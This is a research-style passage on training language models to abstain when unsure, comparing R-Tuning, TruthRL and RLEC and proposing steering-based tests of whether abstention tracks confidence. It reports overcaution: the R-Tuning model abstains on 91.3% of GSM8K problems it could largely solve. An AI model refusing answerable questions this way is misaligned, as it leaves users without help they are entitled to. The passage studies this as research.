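A model can earn most of these rewards without using any estimate of its own accuracy. If it usually fails on questions about minor films, training can teach it to write "I don't know" whenever a minor film comes up. This is a realistic worry because, on questions similar to the training data, Yax and colleagues' models seemed to learn which topics they were bad at. Better abstention on familiar kinds of question therefore cannot show whether training has produced metacognitive control or just a habit of abstaining on certain topics.

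A model trained to abstain on one task can abstain too often on another. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" on questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. They trained a model with each method on CRAG, then tested both models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. The R-Tuning model solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%, so it had not learned to be cautious everywhere.

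It may not have learned to recognise its mathematical mistakes either. It skipped at most 18% of the problems it would have got wrong on GSM8K, compared with at most 55% on CRAG. These upper limits assume that it would have got every skipped problem wrong. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since a model that is usually good at mathematics may rate even its wrong answers above the 50% break-even point. But the low abstention rate on GSM8K is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

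Changing the payoffs tests whether a model's abstention policy is fixed. He et al. found that TruthRL's abstention stayed nearly flat when the prompt stated different targets, which is unsurprising because it was trained with only one penalty. RLEC adjusted its abstention to the stated target, and on competition mathematics it kept adjusting at targets between 90% and 95%, higher than any in its training. The added abstention was selective rather than random, since RLEC's wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones as the target rose. A harder test would state only the penalty for a mistake, as RiskEval does.

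The most direct evidence would come from changing a model's confidence. One way is to run Saxena and Upadhyay's test, which inserts sentences expressing confidence or doubt, before and after training. A model that had learned to weigh these sentences against its own ability would yield to doubt on problems it cannot solve, but not on those it can.

Activation steering would allow a more exact test on a model like RLEC, which should answer only when its confidence is above the stated target. Suppose steering lowers its confidence in an answer from 80% to 60%. If confidence guides the decision, the model should switch to abstaining at a target of 70%, still answer at 50%, and abstain at 90% with or without steering. If steering makes it abstain even at a target of zero, where any answer is worth giving, steering has increased its general reluctance to answer.
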